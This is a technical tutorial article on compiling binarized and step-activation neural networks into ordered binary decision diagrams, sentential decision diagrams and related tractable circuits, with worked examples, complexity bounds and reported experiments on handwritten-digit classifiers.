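# Compiling binarized neural networks into decision diagrams and tractable logical circuits

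## Binarized networks as Boolean functions, and the circuits that can hold them

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose inputs and internal signals take only two values, by convention +1 and −1. In the strict form, its weights are also +1 or −1. An ordinary network stores its parameters as 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and does floating-point arithmetic on them for every input. A BNN can do most of its computation with operations on single bits, which saves memory and time and suits small embedded devices.

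A network that reads n two-valued inputs and returns a yes or a no computes a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n possible inputs. Hardware designers and logicians have long stored Boolean functions in forms that make questions about them easy to answer, and researchers now do the same for networks. Compiling a network means rewriting its function once, exactly, into a form on which chosen questions have fast answers. Because the rewriting is exact, the compiled form and the network agree on every input, and a fact proved about one holds for the other. For some networks, however, the compiled form is too large to build.

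### From layers to bits

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, define a BNN as a chain of blocks. Inside a block each neuron passes its inputs through three layers. The linear layer multiplies every input by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the products and adds a real-valued bias c:

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + c

Batch normalization, a rescaling step that helps training, then computes z = α·(y − μ)/σ + γ, where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and α and γ are learned in training. The sign layer comes last and outputs +1 if z is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The final block of the network instead has a linear layer that gives one score per class and an argmax layer that picks the class with the highest score (the first such class if there is a tie).

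A binarized network is a Boolean function even though every block uses real numbers internally. Batch normalization can move the point at which the sign flips, and a negative α reverses the direction of the test, but the next block still receives only +1s and −1s. Each neuron is therefore a function from two-valued inputs to a two-valued output, and a chain of such functions is another one. With more than two classes, there is one Boolean function per class, true on exactly the inputs that the network puts in that class. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, calls these class formulas and requires that every input satisfy exactly one of them.

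Logic works with 0 and 1, so the signals need a change of units. Let b be the bit for a signal x, with b = 1 when x = +1 and b = 0 when x = −1. Then x = 2b − 1. (Zhang and colleagues print the formula the wrong way round in one place, but their derivations use it correctly.)

In a neuron with ±1 weights, an input that has the same sign as its weight adds +1 to the sum, and an input with the opposite sign adds −1. If L of the n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is L − (n − L) = 2L − n, so comparing the sum with a threshold is equivalent to comparing L with a threshold. In terms of bits, an input with weight +1 agrees when its bit is 1, and an input with weight −1 agrees when its bit is 0. Every neuron of a strict BNN therefore amounts to a cardinality constraint, which is a condition of the form "at least k of these literals are true", where a literal is a variable or its negation.

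### A network with four inputs

As a small example, suppose a network has four input bits, x1 to x4, which it receives as the signed values 2xi − 1. Two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, each take all four inputs, and one output neuron takes h1 and h2. Batch normalization has no effect here (α = σ = 1, μ = γ = 0), and ¬x3 means "not x3".

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1 | x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 3 |
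| h2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −1 | x1 + x2 + ¬x3 + ¬x4 ≥ 3 |
| output | +1, +1 | +1 | h1 + h2 ≥ 1 |

For the hidden neurons n is 4, so the sum with its bias is 2L − 5, which is at least 0 exactly when L is 3 or 4. For the output neuron it is 2L − 1, so one active hidden neuron is enough for it to fire. The input 0100 has signed values −1, +1, −1, −1. Neuron h1 gets −2 − 1 = −3 and stays off, h2 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and fires, and the output neuron gets −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and fires. The example ends in a sign neuron where the definition above has an argmax, but two class scores with weights (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and biases +1 and −1 would give the same decisions.

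What function is this? If x1 and x2 are both 1, then h1 needs only one of x3, x4 to be 1 and h2 needs only one of them to be 0, so at least one neuron always fires. If exactly one of x1, x2 is 1, h1 needs x3 = x4 = 1 and h2 needs x3 = x4 = 0, so the output is 1 when x3 and x4 are equal. If both are 0, neither neuron can reach 3. The network computes

(x1 and x2) or (exactly one of x1, x2 holds, and x3 = x4),

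which is true on 4 + 4 = 8 of the 16 inputs. Nothing in this formula looks like a neuron any more. Many other networks, with other weights and other numbers of neurons, compute the same function, and for any question about input-output behaviour they are interchangeable.

### Two kinds of network under one name

Papers in this field use "binary neural network" for two kinds of network. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) studies networks with 0/1 inputs and step activations (output 1 if the weighted sum is at least 0, else 0) but real-valued weights. Shi and colleagues train with a smooth activation, the sigmoid, and replace it with the step afterwards. Such a network also computes a Boolean function, by the same argument as before. The term "step-activation network" distinguishes it from a strict BNN. Shi and colleagues note that other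 authors' BNNs have two-valued parameters as well as two-valued activations.

A strict neuron can sometimes replace one with real-valued weights. Shi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52. Checking all eight inputs shows that it fires exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true, so a strict neuron could replace it. No strict neuron can replace one that fires when 2A + B + C ≥ 2, because that neuron fires on A alone but not on B alone, and a neuron that only counts would give the same output for both.

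Conversely, every strict BNN can be rewritten as a step-activation network. Substituting x = 2b − 1 turns a weight w on a signal into a weight 2w on a bit, plus a constant that the bias absorbs. A compiler for step-activation networks therefore also handles strict BNNs, but a compiler that relies on counting literals may fail on real weights. The distinction matters most for the resources needed to compile a single neuron, which are much easier to bound when the neuron only counts literals.

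### One answer or many

A truth table for a network with 16 binary inputs has only 2^16 rows, so we can write it out and use it to answer any question about the network's input-output behavior. Shi and colleagues use handwritten digits with 16 × 16 black-or-white pixels, and a table for those would need 2^256 rows.

The usual tool at that scale is a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment satisfying a logical formula or determines that none exists. The user translates the network into a formula, adds a condition that describes a violation of some property ("the image differs from this one in at most five pixels, and the label is different"), and runs the solver. It either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists. Each new question requires another run.

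Zhang and colleagues raise a stronger objection than the repeated effort. They argue that a property such as local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input never change the label, almost surely has a violation, so a solver's report that one exists carries little information. They want to count the violating inputs in the region, because only a count yields a probability, and they suggest that certifying the safety of a car's perception system would require one. A solver could in principle produce the count by finding violations one at a time and excluding each from later runs, but the number of runs would grow with the number of violations.

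Counting is also harder in theory. Shi and colleagues show that the yes/no robustness question for a single input is in the complexity class NP, which includes satisfiability. They also show that computing a network's average robustness over all inputs is hard for PP, a class that contains NP and whose standard problem is deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula. They acknowledge that, as a result, methods built on SAT solving scale to larger networks, while compilation answers a wider range of questions about smaller ones.

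The argument for compiling predates BNNs. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in 2002) describes compilation as moving as much of the work as possible into an off-line phase, so that the effort is spread over all later queries. Darwiche and Marquis say that a single satisfiability test would not justify this effort. The case for compiling a BNN therefore depends on having many queries, or queries such as counting that a SAT solver does not answer directly.

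### Ordered binary decision diagrams

The oldest of the forms used here is the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a graph with one starting node. Each decision node is labeled with a variable and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 1 and one for the value 0. Every path ends in a leaf labeled 1 or 0. The variables appear in the same fixed order along every path, though a path may skip some. An input determines a path from the starting node, which follows the edge matching the value of each node's variable, and the leaf it reaches gives the function's value.

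A complete decision tree over four variables has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision nodes. Two rules shrink it: remove a node whose two edges lead to the same place, and merge nodes that have identical graphs below them. When neither rule applies any more, the diagram is reduced. For the example network, with the order x1, x2, x3, x4, six decision nodes remain:

| Node | Variable | If 1, go to | If 0, go to | Function from here down |
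|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | x1 | B | C | the whole network |
| B | x2 | leaf 1 | D | x2 or (x3 = x4) |
| C | x2 | D | leaf 0 | x2 and (x3 = x4) |
| D | x3 | E | F | x3 = x4 |
| E | x4 | leaf 1 | leaf 0 | x4 |
| F | x4 | leaf 0 | leaf 1 | ¬x4 |

Nodes B and C both lead to D, so the diagram saves space by storing the test "are x3 and x4 equal?" once, although it arises on two routes.

In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, first published in 1986, Bryant proved that for a fixed order every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, up to the naming of nodes, and that this diagram is the smallest one for that order. The reduced diagram is therefore called canonical. Two networks compute the same function exactly when their reduced diagrams, compiled with the same order, match node for node. A function is satisfiable unless its reduced diagram is the single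 leaf 0. Swapping the two leaves negates the function. Bryant also gave a procedure for combining two diagrams with "and", "or" or any other two-place operator. It goes through both diagrams together and handles each pair of nodes at most once, so its running time grows at most with the product of their sizes. Counting the inputs on which the function is true takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

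All this holds for diagrams that share one variable order, and that order has to be chosen. With the order x1, x3, x2, x4, the example needs nine decision nodes instead of the six it needed before. For larger functions, a bad order can make the diagram exponentially larger than a good one would.

### Decomposability and determinism

Darwiche and Marquis study Boolean circuits made of and-gates and or-gates, with negation only at the inputs, and examine which operations each structural restriction makes efficient. Their analysis explains why these operations are efficient on an OBDD and whether a less rigid form could keep some of them efficient.

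The first restriction Darwiche and Marquis single out is decomposability, which requires that the parts joined by an and-gate share no variables. One pass from the inputs upwards then decides satisfiability. An or-gate is satisfiable if any of its parts is, and an and-gate is satisfiable if all of its parts are, because parts without common variables cannot contradict each other. The rule for and-gates fails without decomposability. For example, x1 and ¬x1 are each satisfiable, but their conjunction is not. Of the restrictions they examine on general circuits, only decomposability makes any of their queries tractable by itself.

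It does not make counting cheap. For that the circuit also needs determinism: no two parts of an or-gate are ever true on the same input. The example network shows why. Its output is "h1 or h2", and each of the hidden neurons fires on 5 of the 16 inputs. Adding gives 10, which is wrong, since both neurons fire on 1110 and on 1101. Once the parts of every or-gate exclude each other, the counts add up correctly, and at a decomposable and-gate they multiply. (Where a part of an or-gate leaves out a variable that another part mentions, its count doubles for each missing variable. This small correction costs little.)

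A circuit with both properties is a d-DNNF, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. Every OBDD can be read as a d-DNNF. A node that tests x represents "(x and the function on the 1-side) or (¬x and the function on the 0-side)". The or-gate is deterministic because its two halves require different values of x, and each and-gate is decomposable because x is not tested again below the node.

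Joining two d-DNNFs with an and-gate breaks decomposability if they share a variable, and Darwiche and Marquis show that no polynomial-time method can always repair this unless P = NP. Negating a d-DNNF by swapping its gates turns or-gates into and-gates whose inputs may share variables, and their paper left open whether another method could always negate one in polynomial time. It also left open whether a deterministic polynomial-time test could decide if two d-DNNFs compute the same function, although a randomized test existed.

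### Sentential decision diagrams

*SDD* (Darwiche, 2011) introduced the sentential decision diagram (SDD), a form between the OBDD and the d-DNNF. An SDD branches on formulas over a group of variables, while an OBDD branches on one variable at a time. Instead of a variable order, it needs a variable tree, which is a binary tree with the variables at its leaves. The root of the tree splits the variables into a left group and a right group. The SDD lists cases over the left group such that every assignment to that group falls into exactly one case, and attaches to each case the function that remains over the right group. The cases and the remaining functions are themselves SDDs that follow the subtrees.

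Put x1 and x2 in the left group and x3 and x4 in the right one, and the example network has three cases:

- x1 and x2 are both 1: the remainder is "true".
- Exactly one of them is 1: the remainder is "x3 = x4".
- Both are 0: the remainder is "false".

Those are the three cases used above to derive the function from its neurons. They cover 1, 2 and 1 of the assignments to (x1, x2), and their remainders hold on 4, 2 and 0 assignments to (x3, x4), so the function is true on 1·4 + 2·2 + 1·0 = 8 assignments. Negating the function only requires negating the remainders, because the cases cover every assignment to (x1, x2), which a plain d-DNNF does not guarantee. The full SDD has five branching nodes with 11 cases in total, compared with 12 edges in the OBDD, so it saves almost nothing on a function this small.

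An OBDD is an SDD in which the left group is always a single variable, so any function with a small OBDD also has a small SDD. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for some functions, SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs. Darwiche showed that SDDs are also canonical under extra conditions similar to the reduction rules for OBDDs, and that two SDDs can be combined with any Boolean operator in polynomial time. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the result of a fast conjunction may not be compressed, which means that two of its cases may have the same remainder. The result is then no longer canonical.

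In the table below, "yes" means that some algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the form, and "no" means that none does if P ≠ NP. The entries for CNF (a conjunction of clauses, the usual input of a SAT solver), d-DNNFs and OBDDs come from Darwiche and Marquis. Those for SDDs follow the summary in *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026).

| Form | Satisfiable? | Count solutions | Same function? | Conjoin two | Negate |
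|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | no | no | no | yes | no |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | open in 2002 | no | open in 2002 |
| SDD, same variable tree | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OBDD, same variable order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The conjunction column covers combining only two diagrams. Each combination can multiply their sizes, and a network with a hundred neurons needs a long series of conjunctions, so the full compilation can be slow even if each step is fast.

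Every added restriction also makes a form less compact. Darwiche and Marquis prove that d-DNNFs can be much smaller than OBDDs for the same function. Structured d-DNNFs follow a variable tree as SDDs do but need not list exhaustive cases. Berkholz and Micun recently reported that they can be strictly smaller than SDDs but lose polynomial-time negation and disjunction. Darwiche and Marquis advise choosing the operations first and then the most compact form that supports them. If the only task is to count violations in a finished circuit, that form is the d-DNNF. Building the circuit by combining compiled neurons requires conjunction and negation, which favors OBDDs and SDDs. Zhang and colleagues chose OBDDs, and Shi and colleagues chose SDDs.

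## Turning one neuron into a decision diagram

Zhang et al. and Shi et al. both compile each neuron into an OBDD before combining the neurons. The OBDD's size depends on the neuron's weights. If the weights are all +1 or −1, the diagram is always small and a simple procedure builds it, but with arbitrary real weights, a small diagram may not exist.

### Folding batch normalization into one integer

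A neuron of a strict BNN outputs 1 when α·(y − μ)/σ + γ is at least 0, where y is the weighted sum including the bias c. When L of the n inputs agree with their weights, y equals 2L − n + c. The rest is algebra, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, write out in full. Suppose that α is positive. Subtracting γ, multiplying by σ (a standard deviation, hence positive) and dividing by α all preserve the direction of the inequality, which gives

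2L − n + c ≥ μ − γσ/α, or L ≥ (n + μ − c − γσ/α)/2.

L is a whole number, so we can round the right-hand side up. The neuron fires exactly when L ≥ k, with

k = ⌈(n + μ − c − γσ/α)/2⌉.

For h1 in the example network, n = 4, c = −1 and μ = γ = 0, so k = ⌈5/2⌉ = 3, as before.

If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the neuron fires when L is small enough. This is the same as requiring enough disagreements between inputs and weights. There are n − L of them, and the condition becomes

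n − L ≥ ⌈(n − μ + c + γσ/α)/2⌉.

A disagreement is the negation of the corresponding agreement, so it is also a literal, and the result is again a cardinality constraint. If α is 0, the neuron's output does not depend on the inputs and is 1 when γ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

A larger example, with made-up numbers, shows how much the rounding simplifies a neuron. It has n = 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, with c = 0.3, μ = 12.4, σ = 20, γ = 0.5 and α = 1. Then k = ⌈393.05⌉ = 394. Any μ above 12.3 and up to 14.3 gives the same k, and therefore the same function. With α = −1 and the original values of the other numbers, the neuron fires when at least 381 inputs disagree with their weights. For fixed weights and positive α, a 784-input neuron can compute only 786 different functions, two of them constant (k ≤ 0 and k > 784).

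The formula holds for exact arithmetic. Software that computes batch normalization in floating point may round a near-tie the other way, so that the deployed neuron and the compiled one give different outputs on every input with that value of L. Using the integer k in the deployed network as well prevents this.

The output layer needs a separate derivation because an argmax compares scores. Consider two classes, i and j. Inputs that have the same weight in both scores cancel out. Let m be the number of inputs whose weights differ, and M the number of those that agree with the weight for class j. The score of j minus the score of i is then 2(2M − m) + cj − ci, so j scores at least as high as i when

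M ≥ (2m + ci − cj)/4.

Rounding up the right-hand side again gives a cardinality constraint. Ties go to the class listed first, so a class must score strictly higher than those listed before it. For these comparisons, the threshold rises by one when the right-hand side is a whole number. A network with s classes needs s − 1 constraints per class, or 90 in total for ten digits.

### The grid for "at least k of n"

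To decide whether at least k of n literals are true, a diagram that reads them in order only needs to track how many have been true so far and how many false. Zhang and colleagues therefore arrange the nodes in a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. The node in row i and column j is reached after i − 1 true literals and j − 1 false ones, so it tests literal i + j − 1. A true literal leads one row down, and a false one leads one column to the right. A path leaves the bottom of the grid after k true literals and ends in leaf 1. A path leaves the right side after n − k + 1 false literals, when at most k − 1 can be true, and ends in leaf 0.

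For h1, which fires when at least three of x1 to x4 are 1, the grid has three rows and two columns:

| Row, column | Variable | If 1, go to | If 0, go to | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (start) | x1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 of 4 |
| 1, 2 | x2 | 2, 2 | leaf 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 2, 1 | x2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 2, 2 | x3 | 3, 2 | leaf 0 | 2 of 2 |
| 3, 1 | x3 | leaf 1 | 3, 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3, 2 | x4 | leaf 1 | leaf 0 | 1 of 1 |

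The neuron h2 counts x1, x2, ¬x3 and ¬x4. Its grid is the same as h1's, except that the two outgoing edges are swapped at the nodes for x3 and x4. On the input 0100, the path through h2's grid goes right at x1, then down at x2, x3 and x4 (since ¬x3 and ¬x4 are true), and reaches leaf 1. The path through h1's grid goes right, down and then right out of the grid to leaf 0.

The procedure fills the grid from the bottom row upwards and from right to left, so both targets of a new node already exist. The new variable comes before every variable below it, so each step can skip Bryant's general procedure for combining diagrams and add one node and two edges in constant time. The whole construction takes time proportional to the number of nodes, k(n − k + 1), which is 6 for both h1 and h2. For 784 inputs, the number of nodes is largest at k = 392 or 393, where it is 154,056, and is 784 at k = 1.

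The grid needs no reduction afterwards. Two nodes that test the same variable need different numbers of true literals from the same remaining list, so they compute different functions and cannot merge. The grid is therefore the smallest diagram for its variable order, by Bryant's theorem. Reordering the variables only relabels the grid, so the order does not affect the size of a single strict neuron's diagram. The order starts to matter when several neurons must share one order.

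Zhang and colleagues timed the construction on Hamming balls, which are also cardinality constraints. An input lies within distance r of a given image if at least n − r of its n bits match. For a 784-pixel image of a zero and r = 50, the grid construction took 0.023 seconds and an older dynamic-programming algorithm took 11 seconds. For r = 200, the times were 0.061 and 1,123 seconds. Both algorithms produce the same reduced diagram, so the difference in time comes entirely from how they build it. Using more processor cores slowed both algorithms, especially on small constraints, because the cores had to synchronize. At these speeds, a hundred neurons with 784 inputs take a few seconds to compile, and nearly all the time needed to compile a strict BNN goes into combining them.

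### Integer weights

When literals carry different weights, counting them is not enough, so Shi and colleagues track a running threshold instead. Suppose the neuron fires when w1·x1 + … + wn·xn ≥ T. Setting x1 to 1 leaves a neuron over the other inputs with the same weights and threshold T − w1, while setting x1 to 0 keeps the threshold at T. Once the first k inputs are set, the remaining neuron depends only on the current threshold, so all settings of those inputs that reach the same threshold can share a node.

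If the weights and T are integers, the running threshold is always an integer between −W and W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of T and all the weights. The whole diagram therefore fits in a table with one row for each input and one column for each possible threshold. This gives an OBDD with O(nW) nodes that takes O(nW) time to build.

The neuron that fires when 2A + B + C ≥ 2, which no strict neuron can replace, compiles into a diagram with three nodes that computes "A or (B and C)". Setting A to 1 lowers the threshold to 0, which B + C always reaches, so this edge goes to leaf 1. Setting A to 0 leaves B + C ≥ 2. Setting B to 0 then leads to leaf 0, and setting B to 1 leaves C ≥ 1. The product nW is 3 · 6 = 18, so the bound is loose here.

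For weights of ±1, the grid is a smaller version of this table that contains only the counts from which both outcomes are still possible. For 784 inputs with weight +1 and T = 392, nW is 921,984, about six times the size of the grid.

The bound depends on the magnitude of the weights, and each additional decimal digit multiplies W by ten. Such algorithms are called pseudo-polynomial because they are fast when the numbers are small and slow when the numbers have many digits. Shi and colleagues also apply the method to real weights by multiplying all the parameters by a constant and truncating the results to integers. The resulting diagram is exact for the truncated neuron, which may differ from the original on some inputs.

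### Real weights without truncation

A 2003 algorithm by Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche compiles neurons with real weights exactly. It also fixes the inputs one by one, but it merges the remaining neurons whenever they compute the same function, even if their thresholds differ. One example is the neuron that fires when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52. After A = 1, B = 0, the remaining condition is −1.05·C ≥ −0.63, and after A = 0, B = 1, it is −1.05·C ≥ −0.43. Any threshold above −1.05 and up to 0 gives a condition that holds exactly when C = 0, so the two cases share one node. A = B = 1 leads to leaf 1 and A = B = 0 to leaf 0. The diagram has four nodes, the same number as the grid for "at least two of three".

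Shi and colleagues give a worst case of O(2^(n/2)) nodes and O(n·2^(n/2)) time, and say the algorithm usually does much better. The exponent is n/2 because two limits on the number of nodes per level meet halfway down the diagram. After i inputs, there are at most 2^i nodes, one for each partial input. With m inputs left, there are at most 2^m different weighted sums, so varying the threshold gives at most 2^m − 1 functions that are not constant. The first limit is smaller near the top of the diagram and the second near the bottom. Adding up the smaller limit at every level gives the last column below. In the integer column, the largest parameter is 100, or about two decimal digits.

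| Inputs | Weights ±1, worst k | Integers up to 100, n·W | Real weights, level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25 | 9,000 | 57 |
| 256 | 16,512 | 6.6 million | about 10^39 |
| 784 | 154,056 | 61.5 million | about 10^118 |

The limit for real weights also applies to integer weights, so a nine-input neuron never needs more than 57 nodes. Shi and colleagues could therefore use the exact algorithm in their main experiments on digit images, where the convolutional network has small filters and no neuron has more than nine inputs. For neurons with hundreds of inputs, they truncate the weights.

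Shi and colleagues cite a proof that compiling a linear classifier is NP-hard, so a better algorithm probably can't avoid the exponential growth. A short reduction from subset sum shows why the problem is hard. Subset sum is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some subset of given positive integers adds up to exactly t. Use the integers as weights, add one more input z with weight 1, and let the neuron fire when the total is at least t + 1. Then z can change the output only if the other terms can add up to exactly t. A reduced OBDD has a node that tests z exactly when z can change the output, and one pass through the diagram is enough to check for such a node. A polynomial-time compiler would therefore solve subset sum in polynomial time.

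This argument concerns time and depends on P ≠ NP. A second result concerns size and needs no such assumption. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, study probabilistic classifiers whose decision rule is a weighted threshold, like a neuron's. They credit the O(2^(n/2)) upper bound to Hosaka and colleagues, and a lower bound of the form 2^(c·n^(1−ε)), with a constant c, to Takenaga and colleagues. Some threshold functions therefore have no OBDD of polynomial size. A function that needs this many nodes must have very large weights in every integer version, because the O(nW) construction would give it a small diagram if its weights were small.

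Chubarian and Turán respond by giving up exactness. They prove that a diagram of polynomial size can approximate such a classifier with any chosen error rate, measured under a probability distribution over the inputs. Losing exactness is a serious problem for verification, because the few inputs the diagram gets wrong may be the ones that violate the property.

### How many digits a neuron needs

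Truncation is harmless if trained neurons work well with few digits of precision. Shi and colleagues tested this on USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training a single neuron with 256 inputs to tell zeros from ones, which is roughly logistic regression. They repeated the training with ten random seeds, truncated the weights to different precisions and compiled each version. Average test accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The size of the OBDD grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five all ten runs ran out of memory. Results averaged over all 45 pairs of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern.

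The memory failure is consistent with the bound. If the largest parameter has five digits, nW comes to about 6.6 billion for 256 inputs, a thousand times its value for two digits.

The accuracy figures show that truncated neurons classify test images well, but not how many of the 2^256 possible inputs make a truncated neuron give a different output from the original. Most of those inputs look nothing like a digit, but a count over the whole input space includes them all. A robustness figure for the truncated neuron therefore does not prove how robust the original is. Deploying the truncated neuron solves this problem, because the compiled function is then the same as the running one.

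### Building a neuron's diagram by boosting

Both constructions for general weights need a variable order, and unlike in the strict case, the order can change the size of the diagram. There are n! possible orders for n inputs. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, avoid choosing one by using boosting, a machine learning technique that combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. They list all 2^n inputs of the neuron with their outputs, treat the list as training data, and grow a diagram until it classifies every input correctly. The individual input variables serve as the weak classifiers.

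The algorithm builds the diagram from the top down, one layer at a time. For each layer, it picks the variable that agrees best with the neuron's output, giving the most influence to nodes that many inputs reach and where the outputs are most mixed. Every node in the layer tests this variable and gets two children. The algorithm merges children that have nearly the same share of inputs with output 1, and replaces a child with a leaf if all its inputs have the same output. It stops when a measure of the remaining uncertainty, which is never smaller than the error rate, falls below 1/2^n. A single misclassified input would make the error rate 1/2^n, so the finished diagram is exact.

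Merging nodes by these shares loses the information about which inputs reached each node, so a later layer may have to test a variable again. Tang and colleagues call the result an aligned BDD. All nodes at the same depth test the same variable, but a variable can appear at several depths, so the diagram is not an OBDD.

The size guarantee depends on the neuron's margin ρ. Each choice of weights and bias has a ratio, which is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over all inputs, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The margin is the largest such ratio among all choices that compute the same function. Tang and colleagues prove that the diagram has size O((n/ρ^4)·(n + ln(1/ρ))), and the construction takes time proportional to 2^n times a polynomial in 1/ρ.

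A large margin makes for a small diagram, but margins cannot be very large. With inputs of ±1, flipping an input changes the sum by twice its weight. If the flip changes the output, the sum must move from at least ρ on one side of the threshold to at least ρ on the other, so every input that matters has a normalized weight of at least ρ. The weights add up to 1, so if all n inputs matter, ρ is at most 1/n, and the guarantee is no better than about n^6. Ignoring constants, n^6 is below 2^(n/2) only from about n = 75, where the algorithm would have to go through 2^75 input combinations. For a strict neuron, the guarantee compares even worse, because the grid needs at most about n²/4 nodes.

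The evidence for the method therefore comes from measurements on small neurons. Tang and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on USPS zeros and ones, similar in design to those of Shi and colleagues, then compiled every neuron and joined the results into one circuit per network. The circuits averaged 3,226 gates with boosting and 5,093 with exact OBDDs, for which they kept the smallest result from 100 random variable orders. The boosted circuit was smaller than the exact one in all ten networks, and computing robustness on sample images took about a quarter less time with it. An earlier boosting algorithm by Mansour and McAllester, which picks a separate variable for each node, averaged 4,283 gates.

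Tang and colleagues also compare their method with the integer-weight construction, which produces 37,000 to 58,000 gates. The comparison looks unfair because a reduced OBDD for nine inputs has at most 57 nodes at any precision, and a neuron truncated to four digits should have a diagram of about the same size as the original. The large gate counts probably come from tables whose duplicate nodes had not been merged.

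Aligned BDDs give smaller circuits, but they can test a variable twice on one path, which breaks decomposability. A path can require x to be 1 at one depth and 0 at another, so a path to leaf 1 may correspond to no input. The one-pass tests for satisfiability and counting then fail, and so does Bryant's procedure for combining diagrams. Tang and colleagues therefore use aligned BDDs only to build a circuit for the whole network, which they then either test for satisfiability or compile into an SDD. They expect a smaller circuit to yield a smaller SDD, but they report only gate counts and running times for the satisfiability route.

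## Joining the neurons into one diagram, layer by layer

Once every neuron has its own diagram, a compiler must combine them into one that maps the network's inputs to its decision. A first-layer neuron's diagram tests input bits, but a second-layer neuron's diagram tests the outputs of first-layer neurons, and these intermediate signals must not appear in the final diagram. One direct method replaces each signal with the function that computes it. Another keeps the signals as temporary variables, builds a diagram of how each layer's outputs depend on its inputs, and eliminates the variables when it connects the layers.

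### Compiling gate by gate

*Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019) replaces signals with functions, an approach Shi and colleagues extended a year later. Since an OBDD can be read as a circuit, connecting the output of each neuron's circuit to the inputs of the next layer's circuits gives a circuit for the whole network.

This circuit is exact, but it usually does not allow fast counting. In the example network, the output neuron fires when h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Its diagram tests h1 and then, if h1 is 0, h2, so its circuit is "h1 or (¬h1 and h2)". The or-gate is deterministic, but the and-gate is not decomposable because both of its parts depend on x1 to x4. Of the 16 possible inputs, 11 satisfy ¬h1 and 5 satisfy h2, so multiplying the counts at the and-gate would give 55 solutions instead of the correct 3.

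Shi and colleagues compile the network's circuit into a sentential decision diagram (SDD) from the bottom up. They start with a trivial SDD for each input variable. Then, gate by gate, they apply each gate's operation (conjunction, disjunction or negation) to the SDDs of its inputs. Every intermediate result is an SDD over the network's input variables, and the SDD of the last gate represents the whole network.

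The table shows the steps for the output neuron. As before, x1 and x2 form the left group of the variable tree and x3 and x4 the right. Each entry is the function of x3 and x4 that remains in that case.

| Case | h1 | ¬h1 | h2 | ¬h1 and h2 | h1 or (¬h1 and h2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 both 1 | x3 or x4 | ¬x3 and ¬x4 | ¬x3 or ¬x4 | ¬x3 and ¬x4 | true |
| exactly one is 1 | x3 and x4 | ¬x3 or ¬x4 | ¬x3 and ¬x4 | ¬x3 and ¬x4 | x3 = x4 |
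| both 0 | false | true | false | false | false |

The last column is the 8-solution SDD from the first section. In the column before it, the top two cases have the same remainder, so a compressed SDD merges them into the single case "x1 or x2".

Conjoining two SDDs with the same variable tree pairs every case of one with every case of the other and drops the contradictory pairs. Here, only three of the nine pairs remain because h1 and h2 have the same cases. Neurons with different weights usually have different cases, so more pairs remain and the result can grow. OBDDs behave similarly. When Bryant's procedure computes "h1 or h2" from the two six-node grids, it visits only 5 of the 36 possible pairs of decision nodes and returns the six-node diagram shown earlier.

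The number of operations depends on how many inputs the later neurons have. Each node in a later neuron's diagram takes two conjunctions and one disjunction. A neuron that requires at least 50 of 100 hidden signals has 50 · 51 = 2,550 nodes, so it takes 7,650 operations on sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) over the network's inputs. The SDDs can also grow with each operation. This method therefore suits networks whose later neurons have few inputs.

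In *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, Bertossi and León compile binary networks into deterministic and decomposable circuits solely to compute Shap scores, which measure how much each feature contributes to a decision.

### Small filters on digit images

Shi and colleagues tested the gate-by-gate construction on USPS digits with 16 × 16 black-or-white pixels. Each network has a single output and distinguishes two digits. Its first two layers are convolutional, so each applies a small neuron, called a filter, at many positions with the same weights. A 3 × 3 filter moves across the image in steps of two pixels and produces a 7 × 7 grid of bits. A 2 × 2 filter, also moving in steps of two, reduces this to a 3 × 3 grid, and the output neuron takes these nine bits as input. The neuron diagrams are exact, so each SDD agrees with its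 step-activation network on all 2^256 inputs.

| Digits | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 edges |
| 1 and 2, one random seed | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 cases |
| 1 and 2, another seed | 96.93% | 203 | 440 cases |

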